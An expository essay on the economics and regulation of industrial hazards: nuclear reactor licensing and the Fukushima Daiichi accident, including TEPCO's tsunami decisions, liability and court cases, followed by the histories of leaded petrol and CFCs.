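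A zero-power test provides very little evidence about the accidents people fear. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction had stopped before the core melted. The cooling system failed to remove the heat from radioactive material that had built up in the fuel during months of operation. A zero-power reactor produces almost none of this material and needs hardly any cooling. Aalo plans to test its liquid-sodium cooling without nuclear fuel before using it in a fueled reactor that generates electricity. Antares has dismantled its test reactor to make room for one that should run at full power for six months in 2027.

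Meanwhile, the NRC has been rewriting its rules. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. In October it issued a final rule that lets companies applying for commercial licences reuse data from reactors tested under the Energy Department or the military. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes another final rule, which sets deadlines for the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. The longest hearings should take 18 months, and hearings can begin before the NRC's staff finish their technical review. In November the agency also narrowed the role of its outside committee of reactor safety experts, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

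Supporters of the rule on reusing data included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. They considered the old licensing process slow and expensive. They have a reasonable point that repeating an analysis doesn't make a reactor safer, and delay does harm because fossil fuels kill people in the meantime. Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. Critics objected that some of the data might be secret, and that the Energy Department and the military accept different levels of risk and use different containment standards from those for civilian plants. The NRC answered that it will still review each application independently and that its safety standards have not changed.

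That assurance depends on having people to do the reviews. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. Experience seems to matter. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that plant staff scored slightly better in emergency training where NRC inspectors had more experience. The effect was small, at 0.3 percentage points for a doubling of experience. But Davis-Besse came close to disaster partly because inspectors saw the warning signs and didn't understand them.

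The new reactors are also much smaller than the old ones. Aalo's commercial unit would produce 10 megawatts of electricity, about a hundredth as much as a large conventional reactor, and would contain correspondingly less radioactive material. The worst accident at a single unit should therefore do less damage, although companies plan to install the reactors in groups and close to customers such as data centres. The owners are mostly young companies with few assets, which makes the judgment-proof problem worse. They will also have less financial interest in one another's safety than the utilities that founded INPO, because generally only owners of reactors of 100 megawatts or more contribute to the Price-Anderson pool.

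## The Fukushima Daiichi accident

The worst accident at a privately owned nuclear plant began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a station with six reactors on Japan's north-east coast. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people left their homes. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was an investor-owned utility with regulated prices, like the American utilities before divestiture, but unlike them it had no cap on its liability for an accident. In 2008, engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary had calculated that a tsunami could reach almost 16 metres at the site, where most of the reactors stood 10 metres above the sea.

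### What TEPCO knew

The site was originally a cliff about 30 metres high. In the 1960s TEPCO cut most of it down to 10 metres, which put the buildings on firmer rock and made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling and to unload heavy equipment from ships. The company expected a tsunami of 3.1 metres at most, which it said was the highest level measured after the Chilean earthquake of 1960.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis, which eventually raised the estimated tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres. Many members of the committee responsible worked for power companies. The method relied on historical earthquake records, which contained few large earthquakes off this stretch of coast. That year, a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere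 along the ocean trench off north-east Japan, including off Fukushima. It estimated the chance over thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch.

The subsidiary applied this warning to Fukushima Daiichi during a safety review, and in March 2008 it projected waves of up to 15.7 metres, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). In June, staff took the estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that a barrier in the sea might cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question first. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, later learned of the estimate. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, attended a meeting in February 2009 where a manager mentioned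 that some people expected waves of about 14 metres.

TEPCO had some reason to ask for more research, because its subsidiary had taken a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north and applied it to an area with no record of a similar one. But TEPCO also had physical evidence of large tsunamis. According to its own timeline, in 2008 it received a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami, which struck the region in 869 and left sand far inland. Using that paper, TEPCO calculated waves of about 9 metres, high enough to swamp the seawater pumps. In June 2009 a government geologist complained to a regulatory panel that the safety review had ignored Jogan. The regulator let the work continue at the same pace, and TEPCO told it about the 15.7-metre estimate only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

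A barrier begun in July 2008 would probably have been unfinished when the tsunami came. Watertight doors, or a spare generator on higher ground, would have taken less time and money, and TEPCO could have installed them while the experts debated. Farther south, the private owner of the Tokai Daini plant had been raising the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The work was incomplete in March 2011, and flooding disabled the cooling for one of the plant's three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

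### From flood to meltdown

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while the other three were already shut down for maintenance. The shaking cut off the plant's outside electricity, and its diesel generators started as designed.

As at Three Mile Island, the danger came from the heat that the fuel keeps producing after shutdown. Within hours the heat falls to about 1% of full power. For reactors the size of Units 2 and 3, that is still about 24 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 35 tonnes of water an hour.

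The largest wave arrived about fifty minutes after the earthquake and flooded 12 of the plant's 13 diesel generators, some of which stood in basements. Costas Synolakis and Utku Kânoğlu, whose study TerraDaily summarised, concluded that the low position of the generators doomed the plant. The surviving generator, on higher ground at Unit 6, saved Units 5 and 6. At Units 1 to 4 the water also ruined most of the switchboards, so workers struggled to connect the power trucks that arrived later. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which left the operators without lighting or working instruments.

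Unit 1 had a cooling system that could work without pumps, but its valves closed as the power failed. Managers believed for hours that the system was working, and the fuel began to melt that evening. Unit 2 had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, which ran without control for nearly three days before it stopped. Unit 3 still had some battery power, and its emergency pumps ran until the early hours of 13 March.

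Once the water level fell below the top of the fuel, the metal tubes around the fuel overheated and reacted with steam, producing hydrogen. The gas leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded at Unit 1 on 12 March and at Unit 3 on 14 March. On 15 March, hydrogen that had flowed from Unit 3 through a shared pipe exploded in Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel, and destroyed the upper part of the building. Unit 2's building stayed standing, probably because the Unit 1 explosion had knocked open a panel in its wall, but its containment failed and released a large amount of radioactive material.

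Better emergency work might have limited the damage. In the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), the government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations compared the response with that at Fukushima Daini, a TEPCO plant about 12 kilometres to the south. It found that operators at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 3 had switched off a working pump before preparing another, and the reactor then went more than six hours without water. Staff at Fukushima Daini checked that the replacement worked before switching over. They had electricity from outside, which made the work easier, but the committee criticised the response at Fukushima Daiichi even after allowing for this.

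Senior people in Tokyo made matters worse. On 12 March the prime minister asked whether seawater might restart the chain reaction in Unit 1, and none of the experts present gave him a proper answer. Takekuro then telephoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and pressed him to stop pumping seawater. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping.

### Why Onagawa survived

Another investor-owned utility, Tohoku Electric, ran the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre. All three of its reactors shut down safely, and more than 300 residents whose homes the tsunami had wrecked took shelter at the plant.

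| | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | TEPCO | TEPCO | Tohoku Electric |
| Distance from epicentre | about 180 km | about 180 km | about 125 km |
| Tsunami estimate from the 2002 method | 5.4 to 6.1 m | about 5 m | 13.6 m |
| Ground level at the reactors | 10 m (13 m at Units 5 and 6) | 12 m | 14.8 m, or 13.8 m after the earthquake |
| Tsunami in 2011 | about 13 to 15 m | about 9 m, higher in places | about 13 m |
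| Outside power lines still working | none | one | one |

In the late 1960s, Tohoku Electric first estimated that a tsunami would reach only about 3 metres, much like TEPCO's estimate. Some of its advisers thought a site 12 metres above the sea would be ample. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, knew the history of the Jogan tsunami and insisted on 14.8 metres. The 2011 earthquake lowered the land by a metre, which left the site about 80 centimetres above the water. A 12-metre site would have been about 2 metres under water.

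*Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014) attributes the different outcomes to safety culture. Some evidence supports this. Tohoku Electric searched for Jogan deposits in the 1980s and raised its design height to 9.1 metres, while TEPCO responded to similar evidence by asking for more research. TEPCO also admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years. But TEPCO ran Fukushima Daini too, and that plant survived. Onagawa's height also owed much to one stubborn man, who could just as easily have worked for another company.

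Geology seems to explain more of the original difference. Tsunamis had devastated the coast north of Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, so engineers there had recent, well-documented reasons to build high. Even in 2002, the same official method estimated a tsunami more than twice as high at Onagawa as at Fukushima Daiichi. A more careful company might still have built too low at Fukushima in the 1960s. Geology is a much weaker excuse after 2008, when TEPCO had an estimate that included the missing earthquakes.

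Onagawa was lucky as well. Seawater entered the basement of Unit 2 through an opening for a tide gauge and disabled the cooling for two of its three emergency generators. If the ground had sunk by two metres instead of one, people might now consider Hirai's decision complacent.

### The regulator and the industry

Parliament's own inquiry reported in July 2012. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). The inquiry blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). This is a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

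NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials knew less about reactors than the companies did. The commission found that utilities had lobbied successfully against rules that might help their opponents in court or require changes to existing plants. In the early 1990s, officials considering whether to require plants to prepare for a long loss of electricity asked the power companies to help write the justification for not requiring it. The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA never ordered TEPCO to fix this.

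The government's committee put more weight on how people thought. It described a "myth of safety", shared by officials and operators, that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, and said TEPCO lacked urgency and imagination about tsunamis. Like the other inquiry, it criticised NISA and recommended a more independent regulator. But the two inquiries disagree about what TEPCO's managers needed. Better training and research might have helped if the managers had simply failed to imagine a disaster, but if they understood the danger and used their influence to avoid expensive rules, somebody had to remove that influence.

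The evidence about the blackout rules supports parliament's explanation, because people who had never thought of a long blackout wouldn't have needed a written reason to ignore the possibility. The commission also found that TEPCO treated new tsunami research partly as a threat to its operations, since a regulator or court might use it to stop the reactors. FirstEnergy had a similar reason to postpone its inspection at Davis-Besse. Belief in the myth of safety may still have been sincere, as people easily believe things that save their employer money.

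James Acton and Mark Hibbs argue in a 2012 Carnegie Endowment paper that the plant could have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO and NISA had followed international best practice. Other countries also had private owners and regulators, which is evidence that private ownership alone did not cause the accident. In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power.

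### The harm

Radiation seems to have done far less harm than the evacuation. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the accident. It expects any future increase in cancer to be too small to detect. Doctors have found several hundred thyroid cancers or suspected cancers in people who were children at the time, but UNSCEAR thinks sensitive screening accounts for them. The government has compensated the family of one plant worker who died of lung cancer, under rules that don't require proof that radiation caused it.

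By contrast, Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. Some of these people had fled the earthquake or tsunami, so the nuclear accident did not cause every death. The frail suffered most. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that the death rate among residents of five evacuated nursing homes had risen to 2.7 times its earlier level. The government's committee blamed poor coordination by the prefecture for long delays in rescuing patients from Futaba Hospital, which was inside the evacuation zone. Many frail people would probably have been safer staying indoors, with staff and supplies, until somebody could move them properly.

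In 2023 the government estimated the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen (about $160 billion), made up of 9.2 trillion for compensation, 6.2 trillion for decontamination and soil storage, and 8 trillion for dismantling the plant. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, had estimated 35 to 81 trillion yen in 2019.

These costs are large even compared with the benefits of nuclear power. Japan's reactors had generated roughly 7,000 terawatt-hours by 2011. At the European death rates in the previous section, generating that electricity from gas would have killed about 20,000 people, a loss of $200 billion at $10 million per life. The accident cost about $180 billion, based on the government's estimate and including all 2,300 indirect deaths at the same value per life. It may therefore have cancelled most of the advantage over gas that Japan's nuclear industry had built up in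 forty years. Nuclear power compares much more favourably with coal, which Japan also used a lot.

Closing the rest of the country's reactors also did harm. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less.

### Unlimited liability and the rescue of TEPCO

Under a 1961 law, a Japanese nuclear operator is strictly liable for all the damage from an accident. The law excuses an operator after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government decided that this exception did not apply to TEPCO. Suppliers such as General Electric, which designed the first reactor, are not liable to victims. The law required operators to hold financial cover of only 120 billion yen for each site, about 0.5% of the accident's eventual cost.

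This ought to have made TEPCO more careful than an operator protected by the American cap. But TEPCO's shares were worth about 3.4 trillion yen just before the accident, so its owners could lose only about 15% of what the accident cost. This is the judgment-proof problem again, and its effect can be roughly estimated.

Suppose that a barrier cost 50 billion yen and would have worked, and that the research body's estimate of a 6% chance in thirty years, or 0.2% a year, was correct. The expected loss was then about 47 billion yen a year to society and about 7 billion to shareholders, so the barrier would have repaid society in just over a year and shareholders in about seven. At those odds, TEPCO should have built it out of self-interest alone. If the true chance was a fifth as large, the barrier would have taken about five years to repay society but about 37 to repay shareholders. Limited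 liability can therefore explain the decision only if the managers thought the official odds were much too high. They may have thought so, since the research body had expressed low confidence in its own figure. Putting off construction also cost them nothing that year.

The accident left TEPCO unable to pay its debts without help. In 2011 the government created a fund that gives TEPCO money to compensate victims. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities repay this money over decades, largely from their customers' bills. In July 2012 the fund invested 1 trillion yen in TEPCO in return for just over half of the voting rights. Bankruptcy would have been riskier for the victims, because TEPCO's bondholders had a prior claim on its assets. But the rescue protected lenders from losses, and shareholders kept their shares, although these had lost most of their value. Other lenders to nuclear companies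 may reasonably expect the same treatment, which gives them less reason to question the companies about safety.

### The cases against the executives

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone. A panel of citizens overruled them, and in February 2016 court-appointed lawyers indicted Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto for negligence. The charge covered 44 deaths, mainly of people evacuated from the hospital, and 13 injuries from the explosions, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It reasoned that only stopping the reactors would have prevented the accident, and that the evidence of a large tsunami had not been strong enough to oblige the executives to stop them.

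An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and Katsumata died in 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals, ruling that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to Newsday. The verdicts became final on the fourteenth anniversary of the accident, and The Japan Times (2025) noted that nobody had been held criminally responsible for it.

Shareholders had more success at first. In 2012 a group of them sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four executives to pay 13.3 trillion yen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the court considered the 2002 warning scientifically reliable and found that watertight doors could have prevented the disaster. The four executives could not have paid even a hundredth of that sum, so the award mattered mainly as a finding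 of fault.

The Tokyo High Court overturned it on 6 June 2025. The judges held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

A 6% chance in thirty years is ample reason to buy watertight doors, even if a court needs more than that to call an accident foreseeable. It may be fair not to imprison or bankrupt people over a disputed forecast, but if courts apply this standard of foreseeability to executives, the law gives them little personal reason to prevent unlikely disasters.

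### TEPCO's return to nuclear power

TEPCO restarted its first reactor since the accident on 21 January 2026, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the opposite coast. The company expects the plant, the world's largest nuclear plant, to reduce its spending on fuel. The plant now has a seawall 15 metres above sea level, equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). An alarm stopped the reactor soon after it started, and a damaged electrical part set off a second alarm in March. Commercial operation began on 16 April, nearly two months late, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. Because the state still controls TEPCO, the reactor's performance will provide little evidence about private owners.

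The new regulator has been stricter than NISA. It barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. In January 2026 it also said it would pause its review of another utility's plant over falsified earthquake data, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant* (2026). In November TEPCO announced that the next reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Unit 7, would start more than a year late. The company was behind schedule on a required anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

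## Leaded petrol and CFCs

Exhaust pipes, spray cans and old refrigerators released lead and CFCs in tiny amounts all over the world, causing harm without any accident. Thomas Midgley, an industrial chemist at General Motors, discovered the lead additive for petrol in 1921 and led the team that developed CFC refrigerants in 1928. After the first public warnings, it took about seventy years to get lead out of American petrol, but only thirteen to agree on a treaty limiting CFCs.

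### Engine knock

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. If the compression is too strong, some of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. This explosion, called knock, wastes power and can wreck the engine. Car makers around 1920 therefore kept compression low, which wasted fuel. In an idealised engine with compression ratio *r*, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful work is 1 − *r*^(−0.4). Raising *r* from 4 to 8 increases that share from 43% to 56%, so the same fuel does about a third more work. Real engines waste far more energy, but they also gain from higher compression.

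Midgley found that a few cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock. General Motors patented the use of the additive and in 1924 set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell it. DuPont, which owned a large part of General Motors, made much of the additive.

Midgley had shown that ethanol also prevents knock. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), a newsletter essay without references, argues that General Motors suppressed ethanol because it couldn't patent it. The patent on lead was surely a large attraction, but ethanol also had drawbacks. It contains a third less energy than petrol, and a useful blend needs about 10% ethanol, compared with less than 0.1% lead. According to the essay, Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, said America didn't have enough spare grain. Americans burned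 roughly 9 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, so a 10% blend would have used about a seventh of the corn crop. That is a large share, though American ethanol plants now use more than a third. Refiners could also have blended in benzene or improved the petrol itself, at some extra cost.

### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Workers also died at a General Motors site in Dayton and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in May 1925.

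These deaths came from handling the concentrated additive, and better ventilation could prevent most of them. The harder question was whether exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that they would. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his warning that the poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, also objected to leaded petrol.

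The Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May 1925 and then appointed a committee of experts. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it concluded that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over many years might cause chronic illness. It also asked for further research at public expense. The government didn't pay for it, and Ethyl resumed sales.

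### Robert Kehoe and Clair Patterson

The lead industry paid for the research instead. General Motors had hired Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati, to investigate the workers' illnesses. He became Ethyl's medical director and ran a university laboratory that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl financed. For about forty years he was the main American authority on lead.

Kehoe fed volunteers measured doses of lead and found that they excreted most of it. He also found lead in people who lived far from traffic, including Mexican farmers, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural, but the farmers ate from lead-glazed pottery. He considered adults safe below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). His volunteers were grown men whom he checked for obvious illness, so his studies couldn't have detected a small loss of intelligence in children.

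Kehoe insisted that critics prove harm before anybody restricted the product, but hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to look for it. He may have been sincere. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the scientists who helped early polluters as often well-meaning people who thought they knew best. Even if Kehoe was sincere, the problem remained that the companies with the most to lose from evidence of harm were paying for nearly all the research.

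Kehoe's most effective critic was Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began to study where the lead came from. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Ice from Greenland later showed that lead pollution had risen steeply since about 1940. Kehoe had found lead in everyone because the whole population was contaminated. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 µg/dL for pre-industrial blood lead, which is one five-thousandth of the level Kehoe considered safe.

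Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry and the Public Health Service. In 1972 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a report on airborne lead. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* says that several panel members and contributors had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't rely on the report for its own health assessment, but the lead industry used it in publicity.

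### Getting the lead out

General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, also helped to end its use. It had sold its half of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it backed catalytic converters to meet new limits on smog. Lead ruins these converters, so the company needed unleaded petrol. The EPA required large filling stations to offer it from 1974.

In December 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest of their petrol, this time to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued. In 1976 a divided appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving actual harm, which was the reverse of Kehoe's rule.

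*Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of lower IQ in children at fairly low lead exposures to 1979. That year, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported lower test scores in children who had more lead in their teeth but no symptoms of poisoning. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* puts the usual level for visible symptoms at 60 µg/dL, so doctors who looked only for symptoms would have missed these children.

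In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in petrol by about 90%, to 0.1 grams per gallon. It estimated that this would cost about $600 million in 1986, or 0.6 cents for each gallon sold, and produce benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of the estimated benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, the least certain part of the calculation, but the other benefits alone were worth about three times the cost. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

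Most poorer countries phased out leaded petrol later. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of Shanghai children with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell from 57.8% in 1997, when the city began its phase-out, to 25.7% a year later. By 2006 it was 5.8%. Governments agreed in 2002 to end leaded petrol worldwide. In 2010 Innospec, an American company that made the lead additive in England, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, including in Britain (*Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*).

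### How much of the harm came from petrol

Children also took in lead from old paint, water pipes, soldered food cans and factories, and a blood test measures only the total. In the late 1970s, researchers in northern Italy estimated petrol's share by arranging for refiners to use lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, then tracking that mix in people's blood. Petrol accounted for about a quarter of the lead in the blood of adults in Turin and a smaller share in the countryside. This probably understates petrol's contribution, because lead from petrol burned earlier was already in the soil and food.

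American data suggest that petrol accounted for a larger share of the lead in people's blood. Joseph Annest and colleagues found that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, while refiners cut their use of lead by about half. The country's old lead paint was still in place, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. But food companies were also using less lead solder, so the change in petrol may not account for the whole decline.

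The most widely quoted estimate of the damage comes from Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022). They used national blood surveys from 1976 onwards, inferred earlier children's exposure from the amount of lead in petrol, and applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each level of exposure. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 each on average. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly 6. More than 170 million people had had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as young children. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* calls this the level of clinical concern "of their era", but doctors in the 1960s and 1970s tolerated far higher levels.

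The blood surveys behind the estimate of 824 million lost IQ points measured lead from every source, although news reports often blame petrol for the whole loss. The loss is hard to divide between sources because the first few micrograms do the most damage. The British aviation review cites a study in which IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and by only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. Suppose a child has 20 µg/dL, half of it from petrol. If IQ falls in a straight line between 10 and 30, the child has lost 8.65 points. Removing only the petrol lead would restore 1.25 points, but removing it after all the other lead had gone would restore 7.4. Both figures are correct measures of petrol's effect, although one is about six times the other.

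Leaded petrol was a bad bargain even if it caused only a quarter of the lost IQ points. At $10,000 of lifetime earnings per point, towards the low end of the values economists use, the 824 million lost points are worth about $8 trillion. American drivers burned roughly 3 trillion gallons between the 1920s and the mid-1980s. A quarter of the loss therefore comes to about 70 cents a gallon, which is how much lead would have had to save drivers to break even. The EPA's figure for avoiding lead, 0.6 cents a gallon, is about 2 cents in today's money. Avoiding lead would have cost more with the refineries of the 1930s, but it is hard to see how it could have cost 70 cents.

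That calculation leaves out heart disease, where the estimates are larger and less certain. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2018) followed 14,289 American adults whose blood had been tested for lead between 1988 and 1994, and attributed 256,000 cardiovascular deaths a year in the United States to lead. They adjusted for smoking, income and other risks, but people with more lead in their blood may also have been less healthy in ways the researchers didn't measure. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) attributed 5.5 million cardiovascular deaths worldwide to lead in 2019. The Global Burden of Disease study's estimate of all deaths from lead that year was lower, at about 900,000, largely because it counted only the harm lead does by raising blood pressure. None of these figures separates lead in petrol from other sources.

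Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik (2021) isolated the effect of leaded petrol by studying NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which was exempt from the ban on leaded fuel and used it until 2007. After NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel, deaths among elderly people fell in counties with races relative to other counties. They estimated that each gram of lead caused more than $10 of damage. An American gallon of petrol contained over 2 grams of lead in 1970, although each gram may have done less damage when people were already heavily exposed.

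### What CFCs replaced

Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family in their sleep. CFCs don't burn and are barely poisonous. Midgley demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and DuPont formed a company to sell the new refrigerants as Freon. CFCs made home refrigeration much safer and were later used in air conditioners, foams, asthma inhalers and spray cans.

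The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also caused the damage. CFCs drift around the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine emerges unchanged and reacts again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

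In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Nobody had suspected this before, and even an exceptionally careful company in 1930 would probably have sold CFCs. Tests for flammability and toxicity would have found nothing wrong, because the danger depended on chemistry that scientists didn't yet understand.

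### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the market. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs threatened health by depleting ozone. Meanwhile, it argued that the theory was unproven and regulation was premature.

CFCs were easier to replace as spray-can propellants than as refrigerants. The consumer-goods company S. C. Johnson stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, three years before the United States banned most of them. Many customers were worried about CFCs, and other propellants were cheap. DuPont looked for substitutes for CFC refrigerants in the late 1970s but wound down the work around 1980, when new regulation began to seem unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no buyer would choose them unless regulation required it.

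In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. DuPont backed international limits in September 1986. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Three American senators then asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise. On 4 March 1988 the company refused, saying that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large scientific review coordinated by NASA reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere too. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

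The timing favours scientific evidence as the explanation. DuPont gave up CFCs nine days after the review, in which one of its own scientists had taken part. No obvious commercial change occurred in those nine days. But the evidence doesn't explain what DuPont did in 1986, when scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

Profit better explains DuPont's support for regulation in 1986. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont supported regulation because it would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to make. CFCs had many producers and low margins. International limits would also bind DuPont's European competitors, while a purely American law would have hurt DuPont alone. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the negotiations, is more sceptical that DuPont had a commercial lead. The substitutes were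 also risky, because they needed new plants and years of toxicity tests. And DuPont resisted a complete ban until March 1988, which it had little reason to do if it expected easy profits from one.

Reputation probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from the other two. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and breaking its public promise after the 1988 review would have embarrassed DuPont in the rest of its business. But DuPont had published that promise in 1975 and did not cut production because of it before the review.

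The best explanation is probably that the threat of regulation made CFC substitutes worth developing, which made it financially possible for DuPont to accept the evidence when it became overwhelming. DuPont's record on lead supports this. The company made both CFCs and tetraethyl lead and fought the early rules on both, but it had no replacement for tetraethyl lead to sell, and it never campaigned for a lead phase-out.

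### The ozone layer now

Later agreements turned the 50% cut into a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. Countries have now eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The estimate relies on a model of a world in which CFC use kept growing, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the benefit is clearly very large.

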